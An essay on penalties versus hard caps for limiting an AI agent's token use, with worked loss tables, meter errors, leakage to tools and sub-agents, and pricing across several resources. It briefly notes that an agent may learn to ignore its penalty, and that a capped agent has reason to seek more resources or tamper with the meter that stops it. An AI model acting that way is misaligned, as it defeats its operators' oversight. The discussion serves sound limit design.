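Penalties and caps on an AI agent differ in a way that has no close parallel in pollution control. A penalty is part of the score that shapes what the agent tries to do, while a cap restricts the agent whatever its aims are. An emissions tax and an emissions limit both act on a factory from outside. The factory's owners already want profit, and the tax only changes how they can earn it.

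The company that trains a model controls any penalty used in training, while an operator who rents the model can usually only impose a cap or write a price into the instructions. Liu and colleagues found in testing INTENT that agents that see their spending in the instructions still often exceed their budgets, so an instruction cannot replace outside enforcement.

It also affects how each limit fails. Training does not guarantee that an agent will pursue the score it was trained on. An agent might learn to keep each message short, because short messages went with high scores, and then send many more of them on longer tasks. The table shows the losses from several failures in the flat case of the running example. Each loss is the shortfall from the best outcome, averaged over hard and easy bugs.

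| What goes wrong | Use under the 6.4 million cap, hard / easy bug (millions) | Use under the $3.60 penalty, hard / easy bug (millions) | Loss under the cap ($) | Loss under the penalty ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 / 6.4 | 8.4 / 4.4 | 1.60 | 0.10 |
| The meter misses a fifth of all tokens | 8.0 / 8.0 | 9.1 / 5.1 | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| The agent has learned to ignore the penalty | 6.4 / 6.4 | 12 / 8 | 1.60 | 8.20 |
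| The agent has learned to weigh tokens at twice the penalty | 6.4 / 6.4 | 4.8 / 0.8 | 1.60 | 8.20 |
| The software fails to stop the agent | 12 / 8 | 8.4 / 4.4 | 8.20 | 0.10 |

If a meter misses a fifth of all tokens, an agent under the cap can use a quarter more than the designer intended. Under the penalty, the same error lowers the real charge to $2.88 per million tokens, which adds only 0.72 million tokens of use. The error adds more use under the cap because marginal value falls fairly steeply. If marginal value fell by less than 45 cents with each additional million tokens, the error would add more use under the penalty.

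If the meter is faulty during training, an agent penalised for its resource use keeps the habits it learned until somebody retrains it, whereas a cap works correctly again as soon as somebody repairs the meter. However, a well-trained agent may keep using resources sparingly where there is no meter.

When the agent's goals are wrong, the cap still limits how many tokens the agent uses but cannot make the work useful. If the work is worthless, using 6.4 million tokens does $17.92 of harm. An agent that ignores its penalty and works as long as it would with no limit does $33 of harm on average.

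A binding cap gives a goal-directed agent a reason to seek more resources than the cap allows, so the agent should not control the meter that tracks its use or the mechanism that stops it.

If an agent ignores the $3.60 penalty, adding the earlier ceiling of eight million tokens reduces the loss from $8.20 to $3.20. But a faulty meter weakens both limits if both rely on it. If the meter misses a fifth of the tokens, the agent can use ten million before reaching the ceiling, and it uses about 9.1 million on a hard bug, enough to crash the server in the earlier example. A designer who suspects an error of that size should set the ceiling at 6.4 million metered tokens or check the count against a second source.

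### Who reads the meter

The provider's own count is not always a reliable second source. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, point out that only the provider sees which tokens a model produced. The same text can have different token counts. "Morocco", for example, might be one token or three. A provider that charges by the token could report the higher count, and the customer couldn't tell from the text.

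The audit compares each reported token count with the average number the model would use to write the same text, and adds up the evidence over many answers. In experiments, it detected dishonest reporting within about 70 answers while keeping the chance of a false accusation below 5%. The auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to each next token, so providers of proprietary models would have to agree to share them or be forced to.

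A provider taxed on tokens would want to underreport them. Irwin and colleagues, who propose such a tax, suggest checking reports against the records of the company that owns the computers, then falling back on a standard charge based on average use for that type of model, and finally requiring access to the model itself. They acknowledge that the first two steps are unsolved technical problems.

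A standard charge weakens the incentive to economise, because a run that uses few tokens is charged as much as one that uses many. Santiago's market in permits for particulate pollution has a similar weakness. The Chilean regulator could not continuously monitor about 600 sources, so it used each source's size and fuel to estimate the most it could emit, and required permits for that amount. As Montero explains, this rewards a firm for installing cleaner equipment but not for running it less. Charging an agent for the size of the machine it reserves would likewise encourage it to reserve a smaller machine, but not to use it for less time.

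### When use moves somewhere else

Limiting one resource can shift use to others. If one country charges its steelworks for carbon and its neighbours don't, some production and its emissions may move abroad, which economists call leakage.

An agent under a token limit might make more calls to outside tools. Suppose a paid search saves half a million tokens and costs the company $3, but the agent's score leaves out the cost of searches. If the agent is charged $3.60 per million tokens, searching saves it $1.80. If those tokens would have done about $1.80 of harm, each search loses the company about $1.20.

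Resources don't always replace one another, though. Extra searches usually give the model more text to read, so limiting searches can also reduce token use. In their work on Budget Tracker, Liu and colleagues gave a web-research agent separate caps on searches and page visits, and stopped it when either ran out. Lowering both caps from 100 to 10 reduced the average cost per question, including tokens, from 9.9 to 5.2 cents, while accuracy fell from 12.6% to 10.3%. A designer therefore has to measure total use to know whether a limit has reduced it or only shifted it to another resource.

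Handing work to other agents causes leakage if each has its own limit. Four agents, each capped at 6.4 million tokens, can use 25.6 million in total. Engineers often divide work this way for good reasons, such as the limit on how much text one agent can process at once. According to Anthropic figures that Willison quotes, single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and systems of several agents use about 15 times as many. Counting the other agents' tokens against the first agent's budget prevents this leakage.

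### Why one combined unit misprices some resources

A designer could convert all usage into one unit, for example by counting each search as 50,000 tokens. Ethereum does this with gas, assigning a fixed amount to each kind of operation. *Designing Multidimensional Blockchain Fee Markets* (Diamandis, Evans and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with using a single unit.

First, the conversion rates may be wrong. In September 2016 an attacker slowed Ethereum by repeating an operation whose gas charge was far too low for the work it caused, and the network took a month to correct the rate. Second, the right rates change with demand. When computation-heavy programs fill the blocks, the price of gas rises for everyone, including users who need only bandwidth, even when bandwidth is plentiful. Similarly, if a busy server doubled the price of the agents' combined unit, it would also double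 the price of searches, even though searching might have relieved the server.

Diamandis and colleagues instead give each resource its own target and a price that adjusts to meet it, much like the separate charges for edits, search steps and tokens in *CLAUSE*. The method works for any resource that every computer in the network can measure consistently. If two operations put little load on the network separately but a heavy load when run in sequence, the designer can treat the sequence as a third resource with its own price.

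Separate limits also waste less capacity. Suppose a company's server can handle 640 million tokens a day and its search account allows 12,800 searches, which equal 640 million tokens at the fixed rate. A single budget has to stay at 640 million units because the agents might spend all of it on one resource, so they can never use both fully, which two separate limits would allow. Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2025), in *One-dimensional vs. Multi-dimensional Pricing in Blockchain Protocols*, prove that separate prices produce more total value once prices have settled, provided users bid honestly. But they show that a single price settles faster after demand changes, so a designer whose tasks change every week may lose some of the gain while several prices adjust.

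Another option is to set separate caps and let the agent exchange one resource for another, such as a million tokens for 20 searches. Montero studied this for two pollutants with equal slopes and unrelated cost shocks. In that case, with full enforcement, Weitzman's formula also gives the advantage of allowing exchange over forbidding it, so exchange is better when *b* is greater than *h*.

### Which unit to count

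Each common unit leaves something out.

| Unit | What it measures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Counts differ between models and languages, and leave out tools |
| Computing operations | Work done by the chips | More efficient software lowers the count even if the agent does just as much |
| Money | The bill for tokens and tools together | A fixed sum buys more when prices fall, and some harm never appears on a bill |
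| Time | How long the agent occupies a machine | It includes waiting, and several agents can do more in the same hour |

Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to computing operations because gains in efficiency affect tokens less. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. The model's owner then improves the software so that the same 1,000 tokens need half as many operations. A tax on tokens would stay the same, but a tax on operations would fall by half even though the website would replace as much human work as before.

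That argument works well for a tax meant to follow the economic value of AI's work, but poorly for a limit on electricity use or server load, which may have halved. If so, a charge on operations correctly falls with the harm, while a charge on tokens becomes too high.

A limit on computing operations is also easier to enforce at large scale. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that regulators can detect computing power, measure it and deny people access to it, because large systems need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. A government can withhold chips much more easily than an algorithm that someone has already copied. Sastry and colleagues list among the limits of this approach that it helps less with small models that are dangerous in one narrow field.

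### When each token does more

Better models get more from each token. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* reports that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved Anthropic's results more than doubling the older model's token budget did. The effect on a fixed limit depends on whether the agent needs fewer tokens for the same job or finds more work worth doing, and on whether the harm comes from the tokens or from what the agent does with them. The table uses the flat case and shows token amounts, in millions, for hard and easy bugs.

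| Change in the model | Use under the 6.4 million cap | Use under the $3.60 penalty | Best use if harm per token stays the same | Best use if harm grows with what tokens achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 / 6.4 | 8.4 / 4.4 | 8.0 / 4.8 | 8.0 / 4.8 |
| One token does the work of two | 6.0 / 4.0 | 5.1 / 3.1 | 5.2 / 3.3 | 4.0 / 2.4 |
| Each token is worth twice as much at every level of use | 6.4 / 6.4 | 10.2 / 6.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 | 8.0 / 4.8 |

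If each token does twice as much work as before, the old cap no longer limits anything, because the agent finishes before reaching it. The penalty still works well if the harm is delay on a server, which depends on the number of tokens. If the harm comes from the agent's actions, such as changing other people's files, both the cap and the penalty are too loose. The designer would have to halve the cap or double the penalty to restore the old limit on work.

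If each token is instead worth twice as much at every level of use, the agent under the penalty uses more tokens. This is close to the best response if harm per token is unchanged and no threshold is near. But if harm per token has also doubled, the best levels of use stay the same. The cap is then as well placed as before, while the penalty is too low, and the cap is better by about $1.05 per task. Routine bug fixes probably resemble the first kind of improvement, since a bug needs a limited amount of work. Open-ended research is closer to the second, since a better model can find more worth investigating.
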